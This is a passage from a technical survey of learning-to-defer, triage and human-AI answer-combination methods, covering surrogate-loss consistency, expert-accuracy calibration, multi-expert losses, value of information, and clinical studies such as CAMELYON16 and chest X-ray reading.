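The weights p₁ to p_K add up to 1, so all the weights together add up to 1 + e. A weighted sum of this form is smallest when each output is proportional to its weight. The best outputs are therefore

q_k = p_k / (1 + e) and s = e / (1 + e)

The outputs all have the same denominator, so s is the largest exactly when e is at least as large as the largest p_k. The model then defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the best possible classifier, which is the optimal rule. For example, if the two classes have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and the expert is right 80% of the time, the outputs are 0.39 and 0.17 for the classes and 0.44 for deferring, so the model defers.

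Mozannar and Sontag call this property consistency. A surrogate loss is consistent if the functions that minimize it, out of all possible functions, also minimize the system's error. The loss is also convex in the scores, so any local minimum with respect to the scores is a global minimum, and it requires adding only one output to an existing network.

Consistency doesn't make the classifier specialise, however. The first term of the loss counts every case in full, including those the expert gets right. In the two-group example, where the classifier can fit only one group, A still has 60% of the weight, so the loss still favours fitting it. The result would be 79%, the same as triage. Mozannar and Sontag therefore add a parameter α, which multiplies the first term on cases the expert gets right. With α below 1, the classifier concentrates more on the expert's mistakes. In their simulation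 with two groups and straight-line classifiers, the method beat triage with α = 0 but only matched it with α = 1.

As Verma and Nalisnick point out, the loss is consistent only when α = 1. Suppose that the expert's mistakes within each group of the two-group example are random. At α = 0, the loss favours fitting B. But on a typical case in B, the likelier class has a weight of only 0.95 × 0.45 ≈ 0.43, because the loss ignores the cases the expert got right, while deferral has a weight of 0.55. The model would therefore defer B to an expert who is right 55% of the time, although its own answer would be right 95% of the time. Here, only values of α between about 0.24 and 0.42 give a classifier that both fits B and keeps it. Mozannar and Sontag recommend tuning α on data held back from training, which seems necessary, but the theorem doesn't cover the tuned loss.

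### An expert who is right 150% of the time

A clinic may want to know how likely the doctor is to be right, for instance to warn patients of the risk or to decide which deferrals to drop when the doctor is busy. At the minimum of the Mozannar–Sontag loss, s = e / (1 + e), so the expert's implied accuracy is

e = s / (1 − s)

If s is 0.44, this gives about 0.8. If s is 0.6, it gives 1.5, which can't be a probability. The formula gives a valid probability only if s is at most one half, but softmax allows any value between 0 and 1. Even when the expert is always right and the classifier can only guess between two classes, the correct outputs are 1/4 for each class and 1/2 for deferral. A model that put nearly all the probability on deferral would imply an expert accuracy far above 1, even though it would make the same decision and look more sensible.

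Verma and Nalisnick found that this happens in practice. They trained a model on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and guessed on the other five. The expert's implied accuracy exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the test images. Capping those values at 1 made them valid probabilities but left them overconfident, with an average gap of 7.58 percentage points between the stated probability and the observed share of correct answers.

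Their repair, called one-vs-all, replaces the single choice among K + 1 outputs with K + 1 separate yes-or-no questions. The model estimates the probability that the case belongs to each class, and the probability that the expert will be right. It converts each score g separately into a number between 0 and 1, using the function 1 / (1 + exp(−g)). The loss adds up the errors on all the questions. The model defers when the output for the expert is at least as high as the highest output for a class.

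Verma and Nalisnick proved that this loss is consistent too. On the same CIFAR-10 test, the average gap fell to 3.01 percentage points. They also tried it on photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion, with a simulated expert that had access to patient details such as age. A measure of how far the expert's predicted errors were from the actual ones fell from 26.7 to 8.0. The experts in these tests were simulated, but the fault comes from the formula, so it could also affect a model trained with real doctors.

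With the one-vs-all repair, the class outputs no longer have to add up to 1, so only the probability for the most likely class has a clear meaning. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that one-vs-all may do worse when data are scarce or when some classes are much rarer than others. The output for the expert is now trained to predict whether the expert's answer is correct, as the second model in triage is. The main difference is that this output shares a network with the classifier.

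### Losses for several experts

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 concerns systems that can defer to any of several experts. The obvious extension of the Mozannar–Sontag loss gives each expert a deferral output and adds a log-loss term for every expert who is right. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that this gives too much weight to cases that many experts get right. If six of eight experts are right on a case, it has seven times the influence it would have in ordinary training. Cases on which most experts agree tend to be easy, so training concentrates on cases where the choice of decision maker hardly matters.

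Adding experts also shrinks the outputs, because the denominator is now 1 plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies. Suppose the most likely class has a probability of 0.9 and one expert is right 80% of the time. The outputs are 0.50 for the class and 0.44 for the expert. With ten identical copies of that expert, they are 0.10 for the class and 0.09 for each expert. The correct decision is the same, but the margin has fallen from about 0.06 to 0.01, so a small training error is more likely to reverse the decision.

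*When More Experts Hurt* (2026) argues that a classifier trained to defer to several experts underfits, meaning that it fails to learn even patterns it could represent. With one expert, underfitting requires additional assumptions, but with several it follows from adding up the experts' terms in the loss. The paper proposes a loss called PiCCE, which rewards only the correct expert with the highest score for each case at that point in training. This removes the excess weight created by the added terms, and the paper reports that it resolves the underfitting.

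Montreuil and colleagues object that PiCCE pushes down the scores of all the other experts who were right. If two equally good experts start with slightly different scores, the one with the higher score gets the reward and the gap tends to grow. A specialist who rarely has the highest score may never get any cases. They find different faults in other proposals, such as a loss that Mao and colleagues published in 2025. That loss rewards the total probability on all correct actions, which avoids the excess weight but doesn't distinguish a good expert from a mediocre one when both happen to be right.

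Their own proposal removes the competition between classes and experts. The classifier has an ordinary softmax over the classes, and each expert has a separate output for the probability that the expert is right. When the training loss is minimized, these outputs equal the true class probabilities and the experts' true accuracies. The class probabilities add up to 1, which one-vs-all doesn't guarantee, and no expert's estimated accuracy can exceed 1.

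This solves the calibration problem but loses most of the intended benefit of joint training. The class scores get the same updates whether the experts are right or wrong. If the classifier and the expert outputs share no layers, the method is triage with several experts. If they share layers, the experts' answers can still influence the classifier, but only indirectly. In the two-group example, a version without shared layers would fit A, as ordinary training does.

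*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) also proposes estimating errors and comparing them, for a system that chooses both an expert and what extra information to buy for that expert, such as a further test result. Multiplying a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of information can give the wrong answer. Suppose one expert's expected cost is 0.10 without the extra information and 0.90 with it, while another's is 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the information, but minimizing one such product selects the second expert, because the unused 0.90 still counts against the first.

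One alternative starts from a reference expert whose answer is available for every training case. The model estimates how often that expert fails, and how often each other option fails when the expert is right and when the expert is wrong. If an option errs on 10% of the cases the expert gets right and 60% of the cases the expert gets wrong, and the expert fails on 20% of cases, the option's overall error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. The system adds any fees to each option's estimated error and picks the option with the lowest total. Cases with missing test results still help train the estimate for the reference expert.

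### The reply from the triage side

The gain in the two-group example exists only because the classifier can't fit both groups. An unrestricted model with unlimited data would be right on 95% of each, and triage would then reach 95% as well. A slightly weaker model lowers system accuracy only slightly. If it is right on 93% of each group, triage gives group A to the expert and group B to the classifier, and the system reaches 94.2%.

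Separate training is also consistent, so the argument for joint training depends on limited capacity and data. Even if a large network could represent a boundary, a hospital may have too few examples for the network to learn it. Mozannar and Sontag also argue that one network with an extra output should need fewer examples than two separate networks.

To favour joint training, a guarantee would have to apply to limited models. Mozannar and Sontag discuss one candidate, realizable consistency. It requires that if some permitted classifier and deferral rule together make no errors, minimizing the surrogate loss leads to a pair that makes almost none. They prove that the mixture of log loss and error count described above has this property, though it isn't consistent in the ordinary sense and is hard to minimize. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert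 Deferral* (2025) uses separate functions for predicting and deferring, and proves consistency bounds for particular sets of models. These bounds limit how far the system's error can be from its optimum, given how far the surrogate loss is from its own.

Such bounds can be loose. For a surrogate loss for dividing cases among fixed experts, *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* proves that the excess cost is at most 2√(Cu), where u is the excess surrogate loss and C is the highest possible cost. With C = 1, a surrogate loss within 0.01 of its minimum guarantees only that the cost is within 0.2 of the optimum. Guaranteeing a cost within 0.02 requires a surrogate loss within 0.0001 of its minimum. The bound describes the worst case, so actual results may be much better, and it doesn't show which method a hospital should use.

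Specialisation also has practical drawbacks. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) discuss them in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, using the example of online fraud, where analysts review perhaps 5% of purchases. A classifier that has specialised in the cases it keeps can't give the analysts a useful score on the deferred ones, although analysts often rely on such a score. The system also becomes fragile, because if the analysts are suddenly unavailable, the classifier has to decide cases it was never trained to handle. In the two-group example, losing the expert would leave the clinic with 68% accuracy, compared with 77% for the ordinary classifier. If the expert read 5% of cases, accuracy would still be only about 70% with the specialised classifier, compared with 77% with the ordinary one.

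Joint training also generally needs the expert's answer for every training case, which few workplaces record. Mozannar and Sontag suggest training a model of the expert's errors on the cases that do have answers and using it to fill in the rest. Leitão and colleagues reply that this fails when the recorded cases aren't a random sample. Fraud analysts mostly see purchases that an earlier classifier was unsure about, so their record is weak evidence of how they would do on the others. Triage has the same problem, since it also has to estimate the expert's error from past cases. A deferral system also can't easily retrain on its own records, because the cases it kept have no expert answer.

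Leitão and colleagues suggest studying the opposite order, in which developers first train the classifier on all cases and then fit a deferral rule to the classifier and the available staff. Madras and colleagues had briefly mentioned a step in this direction, in which the deferral output's training signal is kept from reaching the classifier so that the classifier remains a good predictor on its own, but, as Leitão and colleagues note, they reported no results for it.

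## Asking the expert and combining the answers

Triage and learning to defer both adopt either the classifier's answer or the expert's. The third option treats the expert's answer as further evidence, which may reflect information the classifier lacks. It then matters less whether the doctor or the classifier is surer. The clinic should work out how much the doctor's answer would improve the final decision, and whether that is worth the doctor's time.

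### What an answer is worth

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, built a system that makes this calculation with three models:

1. p(y | x) gives the probability of each class y for the input x, as an ordinary classifier does.
2. p(h | x) gives the probability of each answer h that the expert might give.
3. p(y | h, x) gives the probability of each class once the expert has answered h.

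The system needs the second model because it has to decide whether to ask before it knows what the expert will say. Let u(a, y) be the value of the final answer a when the correct class is y, for example 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Let c be the cost of asking, in the same units. Without asking, the system can expect

max over a of [Σ p(y | x) u(a, y)]

where the sum runs over the classes. To find what it can expect if it asks, the system works out the best final answer for each reply the expert might give, and weights the results by how likely each reply is:

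Σ p(h | x) × max over a of [Σ p(y | h, x) u(a, y)] − c

The system asks when the second number is larger. The difference between the two, before subtracting c, is called the value of information.

Suppose a classifier gives "refer" a probability of 0.7, and the doctor is right 90% of the time whether or not the patient needs a referral. If the doctor says "refer", the probability rises to 0.95. If the doctor says "don't refer", it falls to 0.21 and the system changes its answer. Expected accuracy rises from 0.7 to 0.9, so the system should ask whenever the penalty for asking is below 0.2.

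Now suppose the classifier starts with a probability of 0.95. If the doctor replies "don't refer", the probability falls to 0.68, which isn't enough to change the decision. The doctor's reply still carries information, but its value is zero because no reply would change what the clinic does.

In the simpler version of the system, Wilder and colleagues train the three models separately and calibrate each one, since the calculation takes their probabilities at face value. They describe the method of Raghu and colleagues as the closest earlier work to this version. In the other version, they train all three models together for the performance of the whole system. To make this possible, they replace each choice of a best answer with a weighted average that favours the better answers, and the decision to ask with a number q between 0 and 1. The training loss on a case is then

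loss of [q × p(y | h, x) + (1 − q) × p(y | x)] + q × c

The classifier's own prediction has less influence on cases where the system is likely to ask the expert, as in the objective of Madras and colleagues. Joint training can spoil the calibration, so Wilder and colleagues refit the calibrators at regular intervals.

They also tried a more direct method without the value calculation. One function predicts the class and another outputs q. The system asks the expert when (1 − q) times the classifier's confidence is less than q, and then adopts the expert's answer. With q = 0.45 and a confidence of 0.7, for example, it asks, because 0.55 × 0.7 = 0.385, which is less than 0.45.

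### Galaxies and lymph nodes

Wilder and colleagues tested both methods on two tasks. In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sort pictures of galaxies into five classes. The expert was a single volunteer, and the correct answer was the consensus of more than 30. The researchers trained on 10,000 galaxies and tested on 4,000. The other task, CAMELYON16, is to find breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. A pathologist with unlimited time supplied the correct answers, and pathologists working under realistic time pressure served as the expert. These pathologists gave answers for only 127 slides.

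The table shows how much joint training reduced the total loss of the three-model system, compared with training the models separately. The loss includes errors and a penalty for asking the expert, and the figures cover penalties from 0 to 0.2. In the last column, a missed cancer counts as twice as bad as a false alarm.

| Task | Size of the networks | Average reduction | Range | Average, missed cancers doubled |
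|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | one layer | 38.9% | 21.8% to 73.3% | – |
| Galaxy Zoo | two layers, 50 units | 9.0% | 2.1% to 14.0% | – |
| Galaxy Zoo | two layers, 100 units | 8.9% | −1.1% to 13.5% | – |
| CAMELYON16 | one layer | 4.5% | −3.1% to 10.4% | 5.1% |
| CAMELYON16 | two layers, 20 units | 1.8% | 0.3% to 2.7% | 1.9% |
| CAMELYON16 | two layers, 50 units | 0.03% | 0.0% to 2.3% | 1.7% |

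Wilder and colleagues report gains of 21–73% for one-layer models on Galaxy Zoo and around 2% for deeper models on CAMELYON16. The tasks differ as well as the model sizes, so size may not explain the whole difference. But smaller models gain more within each task, as expected from the argument about limited capacity. On Galaxy Zoo, the average gain falls from 39% to 9% when the networks get a second layer. On CAMELYON16, it falls from 4.5% to less than 2%.

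Doubling the penalty for a missed cancer also increased the gains from joint training, though mostly only slightly. For the direct method with two-layer networks, joint and separate training had tied when both kinds of error were penalized equally, but with the doubled penalty joint training reduced the loss by up to 10%. With only 127 slides, some of the differences for the three-model system on this task could be due to chance. All the Galaxy Zoo differences were statistically significant.

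More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a region that contained only 10% of the slides, and two features of the slides were enough to identify this region. The separately trained classifier erred on 29% of the slides there, and the jointly trained one erred on none. The jointly trained classifier made more errors in another region, where the pathologists were almost always right. Overall, joint training reduced the loss by 2%. The first region held only about 13 of the 127 slides, so the jointly trained classifier may make errors there on new slides, but its errors shifted in the intended direction.

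On Galaxy Zoo, joint training made the classifier alone worse on one of the five classes, but the whole system's error on that class fell. The system queried the volunteer slightly more often, but not enough to explain the improvement, so it had probably learned which galaxies in that class to query the volunteer about.

### When combining can beat choosing

These experiments compare joint training with separate training, so they don't establish that a system should combine the expert's answer with the model's instead of adopting one of them. That choice depends on the number of classes and how much the expert tells the system.

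With two classes and a yes or no from one expert, combining the model's and expert's answers can't do better than correctly choosing which one to follow. For a group of cases that look the same to the model, a combining rule sets one answer for when the expert says yes and one for when the expert says no. This leaves four possible rules: always answer yes, always answer no, repeat the expert's answer, or give the opposite. The last makes sense only if the expert is wrong more often than right. The better of the first two is the model's own answer. Every sensible rule therefore follows either the model or the expert on that group, and triage can make that choice without asking the expert first. This also holds when one kind of error is worse than the other, as long as "the model's answer" means the answer with the lower expected cost.

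The argument fails with three classes. Suppose the model gives a group of cases probabilities of 0.45 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.10 for C. When the case is A or B, the expert names it correctly 60% of the time and otherwise says C. When the case is C, the expert is always right. The table shows how often each combination of true class and expert reply occurs.

| True class | Expert says A | Expert says B | Expert says C | Total |
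|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.27 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| B | 0 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The model alone is right 45% of the time, and the expert alone is right 27 + 27 + 10 = 64% of the time. But when the expert says C, the case is C only 10 times in 46, and it is A or B 18 times each. The best combination therefore accepts the expert's answer when it is A or B, and answers A (or, equally good, B) when the expert says C. It is right 27 + 27 + 18 = 72% of the time.

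Combining the answers works because whether to follow the classifier or the expert depends on what the expert says. A deferral rule has to choose before the expert answers, so it can reach at most 64% here. Asking is worth 0.27 to a system that can combine the answers, but only 0.19 to one that has to adopt the expert's. If the penalty for asking is 0.2, only the system that can combine answers should ask.

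However, the combination never identifies a case of C, which a clinic would be unlikely to accept if C is a rare and dangerous disease. Once missing a case of C counts more than 1.8 times as much as any other error, it is better to believe the expert who says C, and combining the answers is no longer better than adopting the expert's answer.

This helps to explain a result that might seem to count against combining. In their direct method, Wilder and colleagues could have trained a separate model to produce the final answer after hearing from the expert. They got better results by adopting the expert's answer. Their explanation is that it is often the right thing to do after asking, and that another model only adds parameters to estimate. On CAMELYON16, which has two classes, even an ideal combination couldn't have helped. Galaxy Zoo has five classes, so there was room for a gain, but a system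 has to learn the expert's habits from data before it can exploit them. (The three-model system does keep a combining step, p(y | h, x).)

Combining the answers can also help with two classes if the expert says more than yes or no. Suppose the model gives "refer" a probability of 0.7. The doctor is sure in half of such cases and right in 95% of those, and unsure in the other half and right in 60% of those. Always following the doctor gives an accuracy of 77.5%. Following the doctor only when the doctor is sure, and the model otherwise, gives 82.5%. This works only if the doctor's confidence reflects how likely the doctor is to be right.

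### Combining with a confusion matrix

The three-class example used a record of the expert's habits, namely how often the expert gives each answer to cases of each class. Such a table is called a confusion matrix. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, turned the calculation into a general method. If φᵢⱼ is how often the expert answers i when the true class is j, and mⱼ is the model's calibrated probability for class j, then after the expert answers i

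probability of class j = φᵢⱼ mⱼ / Σ φᵢₖ mₖ

where the sum runs over all classes k. For the reply C in the example above, the products are 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 for A, the same for B, and 1 × 0.10 = 0.10 for C.

The simplest alternative is a weighted vote, but Kerrigan and colleagues point out that with only two voters it can never be more accurate than the better of the two, because the voter with the larger weight always wins. Their method can do better because the model's confidence varies from image to image. In one of their examples, a person mistook a picture of a bear for a dog, and the model gave "bear" a calibrated probability of 0.78. The combined probability of "bear" was still 0.74. If the model had been less sure, the person's answer could have prevailed.

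Tests of the method used two sets of images labelled by online workers. CIFAR-10H has ten classes, and ImageNet-16H has sixteen classes and deliberately distorted pictures.

| Images | Person's error | Model's error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 4.62% | 6.10% | 2.85% |
| ImageNet-16H | 9.99% | 11.1% | 6.62% |

Ten labelled examples were enough to fit a combination that beat both the person and the model. Ten examples are too few to fill in a table of 100 entries, so the method starts by assuming that the person is right about as often as the model was on its training images, and that the errors are spread evenly over the other classes. With so little data, the result must depend mostly on this assumption and on the model's confidence. Another comparison also suggests that the confidence contributed much of the improvement. When Kerrigan and colleagues used only the model's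 answers and not its probabilities, combining them with the person's answers did not help on CIFAR-10H.

They also made the model more or less confident without changing any of its answers. When the model was overconfident, its answers overrode the person's too often and the combined error approached the model's own, while an underconfident model brought the combined error close to the person's. The calibrated model had a lower combined error than either.

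The formula assumes that, once the true class is known, the person's answer gives no further information about the model's output. A blurred picture that misleads both the person and the model breaks this assumption. Kerrigan and colleagues found only weak dependence in their two datasets and warn that the results may not carry over to other tasks.

With two classes and an expert who is equally reliable on both, the formula follows the person or the model, whichever is more likely to be right, as triage does. With ten or sixteen classes it can do more, but Kerrigan and colleagues compared it only with the person and the model separately, not with a deferral rule that used the same probabilities, so it is unclear how well such a rule would have done. Because a person has to look at every image, the combination is an alternative to triage mainly for clinics where a doctor will read every case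 anyway.

### Testing whether the expert knows something more

Before building any of these systems, a hospital might want to know whether its doctors have information that a model lacks. Comparing their accuracy with the model's doesn't answer this. A doctor may notice something important that is missing from the model's inputs and still be less accurate overall because they are careless with everything else.

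*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposed a test that avoids the problem. It pairs patients whose recorded data are identical, then swaps the doctors' decisions within randomly chosen pairs. If the doctors use nothing beyond the recorded data, the swapped decisions should be about as accurate as the real ones. The test repeats the random swapping many times. If the real decisions are almost always more accurate, the doctors must know something that the data don't contain.

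They applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract, whom doctors had to admit or discharge. Hospitals often use the Glasgow-Blatchford score for this decision, which adds up points for nine characteristics such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The study counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or returned within that time.

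The doctors admitted 86% of the patients and were right about 55% of them. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60%. The doctors caught 99% of the patients who needed care, and the score would have caught 98%. By these figures, a hospital could replace the doctors' decision with the score and lose very little.

The test found otherwise. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine characteristics, swapping the doctors' decisions changed the number of errors in 44. In each of these 44 pairs, the doctors had admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one needed care. They had admitted the right one in 42. No model that uses only those nine characteristics could have told the two patients apart. The doctors might have known, for example, that a patient was taking blood thinners, which the score does not include.

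However, the decision to admit a patient can affect the outcome. A patient can have an urgent procedure in hospital but not at home, so admitting someone makes the records more likely to show that admission was needed. Alur and colleagues argue that this matters less here because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, decides on the procedure, and because the researchers could see whether discharged patients came back. Still, this effect could account for some of the 42 pairs. A model with access to the patients' medication might also close part of the gap.

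Even a clear result doesn't guarantee better decisions. In the earlier example with a classifier at 0.95, the doctor's reply is informative, and such a test would detect this given enough patients, but the reply never changes the answer. Alur and colleagues describe private information as necessary for complementarity, in which the classifier and expert together do better than either alone.

Identical patients are rare when the input is an image. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore replaced "identical" with "indistinguishable to any model in a chosen class". They divide the cases into groups within which every such model's predictions are almost unrelated to the outcome, although the models may tell the groups apart very well. The method then uses the expert's answer to predict the outcome separately in each group.

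Their main theorem says how much this helps. Within a group, using the expert's answer lowers the average squared error, compared with any model in the class, by at least

4 × (covariance of the expert's answer and the outcome)²

apart from a small allowance for imperfect groups. Suppose half the patients in a group are ill, and a doctor who says "ill" for half of them is right 80% of the time. No model can do better than give everyone a probability of 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. With the doctor's answer the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, and the error falls to 0.16. The covariance is 0.15, and 4 × 0.15² is exactly the difference of 0.09. If the doctor's answers are unrelated to the outcome, the method gives them no weight.

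A lower squared error means better probabilities, which can be useful for warning patients or ordering further tests even when the yes-or-no decision stays the same. In the 0.95 example, asking the doctor lowers the squared error from about 0.048 to 0.036 without changing any decisions.

In a test on chest X-rays, Alur and colleagues found that the models often outperformed the radiologists on average, but that the radiologists' judgment could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients. A hospital could identify these patients in advance, so the result is useful for deferral as well as for combining answers. The researchers also found that the radiologists' judgment helped a lot when several models agreed. Models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is a poor reason to leave the radiologist out.

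### Letting the doctor do the combining

In all of these methods, software combines the answers. Hospitals usually show the model's prediction to a doctor instead, who then decides. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with 227 professional radiologists and 324 past patients. Each radiologist read chest X-rays under four conditions: with or without the patient's clinical history, and with or without the predictions of CheXpert, a classifier that uses only the X-ray. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The study treated the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as correct.

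Agarwal and colleagues first circulated the study in July 2023, and CheXpert dates from 2019, so its accuracy is a poor guide to that of current systems. CheXpert was still more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, which means that it scored a randomly chosen patient with the finding higher than one without it 85% of the time. A formula that combined the classifier's output with the radiologists' probabilities had an AUC of 0.88. Combining can produce a gain here, even with only two classes, because the radiologists gave probabilities instead of a yes or no, and AUC measures the ranking of patients, not the final decisions.

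The radiologists did have useful private information, since seeing the clinical history brought their probabilities 4% closer to the correct answers. Seeing the classifier's predictions moved their probabilities 18% closer to those predictions, but didn't significantly change their accuracy on average, because their readings improved when the classifier was confident that a finding was absent and got worse when it was uncertain.

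A person who weighed all the evidence correctly would have gained from the predictions on average, whatever the classifier's confidence. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists revised their opinions. It describes each probability as odds, so that 0.2 becomes 1 to 4, and works with the logarithm of the odds:

revised log odds = 0.26 × (evidence from the classifier) + 0.88 × (log odds before seeing it)

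A perfect reasoner would set both weights to 1. The radiologists gave the classifier's evidence far too little weight compared with their own. This mistake alone would only have reduced the benefit of the advice.

The other mistake can make advice harmful. The radiologist and the classifier look at the same X-ray, so the radiologist has already taken into account much of what the classifier reports. In the best-fitting model, however, radiologists treated the prediction as independent evidence. Suppose that 10% of all patients have a finding, and 30% of those with a certain classifier output have it. Taken alone, that output is evidence for the finding. A radiologist whose own estimate was 40% would, with the estimated weights, move up to about 50%. But if the 40% already reflects the same evidence in the image, the classifier's lower figure may well be a reason to move down. The radiologists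 in the study did raise their probabilities when the classifier's output was between 0.2 and 0.6, when they should have lowered them.

The effect varied between radiologists, 48% of whom did better with the predictions. Neither experience nor accuracy without assistance reliably predicted who would gain. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin, in which the gains were larger for radiologists who judged their own accuracy better.

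They then used the data to work out whether the classifier, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the predictions should decide each case, based on the classifier's output. They valued radiologist time at 10 dollars per patient. If missing one common finding, a cloudy area in the lung, costs less than 100 dollars, the classifier should decide almost every case. If the cost is very high, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the predictions. This division would reduce the cost of errors and also save about 4.90 dollars per patient compared with having unassisted radiologists read every case. Radiologists who saw the predictions took slightly longer to read a case.

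This strongly supports choosing between the classifier and the doctor over having the doctor combine their answers. It is weaker evidence against combining the answers by formula, which did raise the AUC. The delegation policy was calculated from the experiment's data, and nobody tried it on new patients. Radiologists might read differently if they knew that they were getting only the harder cases. They might also report different probabilities if they knew that a formula would adjust them, a question Agarwal and colleagues leave to future work. Training could also change the result, since the best policy would have given many more cases to radiologists with access to the predictions if they had used the predictions correctly.

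Montreuil and colleagues' method for choosing both an expert and the information to give them could in principle decide when to show a prediction. It applies the value-of-information test in the opposite direction, to what the expert should be told, so an expert who would misuse a prediction doesn't get it. They tested the method on a fact-checking task and on the purchase of sensitive personal data. When every source was available during training, it had the lowest average loss at every price they tried. But their experts are fixed functions, which can answer the same case with and without each piece of information. A radiologist can't easily forget a prediction, and in the part of the radiology experiment that repeated each patient under all four conditions, radiologists had to wait at least two weeks before seeing the same X-ray again.

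## Whether the two uncertainties can be estimated and compared

Triage requires estimates of how likely the classifier and the expert each are to err on a case, before either has answered it. The examples so far supplied both numbers, but a hospital has to estimate them and make sure they are on the same scale. The classifier's number looks easier to get, because a classifier already gives every class a score.

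### What the classifier's scores measure

The simplest ranking in the triage study by Raghu and colleagues uses the variance score m(1 − m), which is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability m. This score measures how evenly the classifier splits its probability between the two answers, not its chance of error. If m is 0.6 and calibrated, the answer "refer" is wrong 40% of the time, but the variance score is 0.24. If the doctor errs on 30% of such photographs, a hospital that compared 0.24 with 0.30 would leave them with the classifier, even though the classifier errs more often than the doctor.

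The variance score can even rank cases in the wrong order when the threshold isn't 0.5. Raghu and colleagues set their threshold by the number of patients the doctors referred, so it may not be 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, the classifier answers "refer" for a photograph with m = 0.35 and for one with m = 0.5. That answer is wrong 65% of the time for the first and 50% for the second. But the second has the higher variance score, 0.25 against 0.23, so the hospital would defer it first even though the classifier is more likely to be wrong about the other.

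Both calculations assume that m is calibrated, and neural networks often aren't. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration had been getting worse even as networks made fewer classification errors, and linked the problem to network size and training methods. The networks are typically overconfident, and *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes temperature scaling as the standard fix. This method divides the network's raw class scores by one number T, the temperature, before softmax turns them into probabilities. The probabilities move closer together if T is above 1 and further apart if it is below 1. Developers choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit a set of held-out labelled cases, keeping the rest of the network fixed.

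With two classes, temperature scaling that divides the raw scores by 2 replaces the odds with their square root. A confidence of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, becomes about 0.81, or odds of 4.4 to 1. The classifier's answers at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. The order of the cases by confidence also stays the same, so a clinic that always defers the 200 cases with the lowest confidence would defer the same 200. The scaling matters when someone compares the confidence with another number, such as a doctor's error probability, as triage requires.

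A single T can correct only a general tendency towards overconfidence or underconfidence. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.87 on every photograph of two equally common kinds, and is right on 99% of one kind and 75% of the other. It is right on 87% overall, so it is perfectly calibrated and temperature scaling has nothing to correct. If the doctor is right on 85% of each kind, triage leaves every photograph with the classifier, and accuracy is 87%. Giving the doctor the kind on which the classifier is weak would raise accuracy to 92%. So triage needs calibrated estimates that also separate the cases where the classifier is more accurate from those where it is less accurate.

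An ensemble can provide some of this extra information. Developers train several networks from different random starting points, average their probabilities, and compute the entropy of the average, −Σ p log p. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when two classes have half each. If ten networks all give "refer" a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 and the photograph is probably ambiguous. If five networks give 0.99 and five give 0.01, the average is still 0.5 and its entropy is still 1, but each network's own entropy is only 0.08. The remaining 0.92 comes from differences between the networks' predictions, which suggests that the photograph is unfamiliar and that the training data did not determine how to classify it.

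Entropy isn't an error probability either. With sixteen classes, a classifier might give one class 0.7 and each of the others 0.02. The entropy is 2.05 bits, although the answer is wrong only 30% of the time. An even split between two classes has a lower entropy, 1 bit, but leads to an error half the time. As with the chest X-ray models, agreement within an ensemble doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

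### Cases unlike the training data

Developers choose the temperature using ordinary cases, so it may not suit unusual ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compared many image classifiers after temperature scaling and found that calibration error tended to rise for all of them as the test images became less like the training images. It also describes how a normally underconfident network may look better calibrated on unfamiliar images, because networks tend to be overconfident on such images and the two errors offset each other.

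Learning to defer has the same weakness. Pearson (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, a master's thesis on financial fraud, points out that fraudsters change their behaviour once a detection system starts catching them. The classifier may then be confident and wrong, and a deferral rule learned from the old cases may not defer the new ones. Pearson proposes two remedies. One adjusts the classifier's probabilities according to how common similar inputs were in the training data, which reduces overconfidence on unfamiliar cases. The other identifies unfamiliar cases before the deferral rule is applied and sends them straight to people. In the thesis, both did better than existing methods, particularly when conditions changed, though the experts were simulated. Neither remedy depends on joint training, so a hospital could add a similar check to triage.

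The calibration studies of 2017 and 2021 tested image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about current systems, especially language models. A language model's confidence can be measured by the probability of the words in its answer, the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer, or a percentage it states when asked. These measures can differ on the same question, and a developer would have to check each one against correct answers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models that can hand questions to experts who may be busy. It proves limits on regret, which is the extra loss from learning a good deferral rule while already answering questions. Low regret in the long run doesn't rule out many bad deferrals at the start, so an accurate initial measure of confidence would still be useful.

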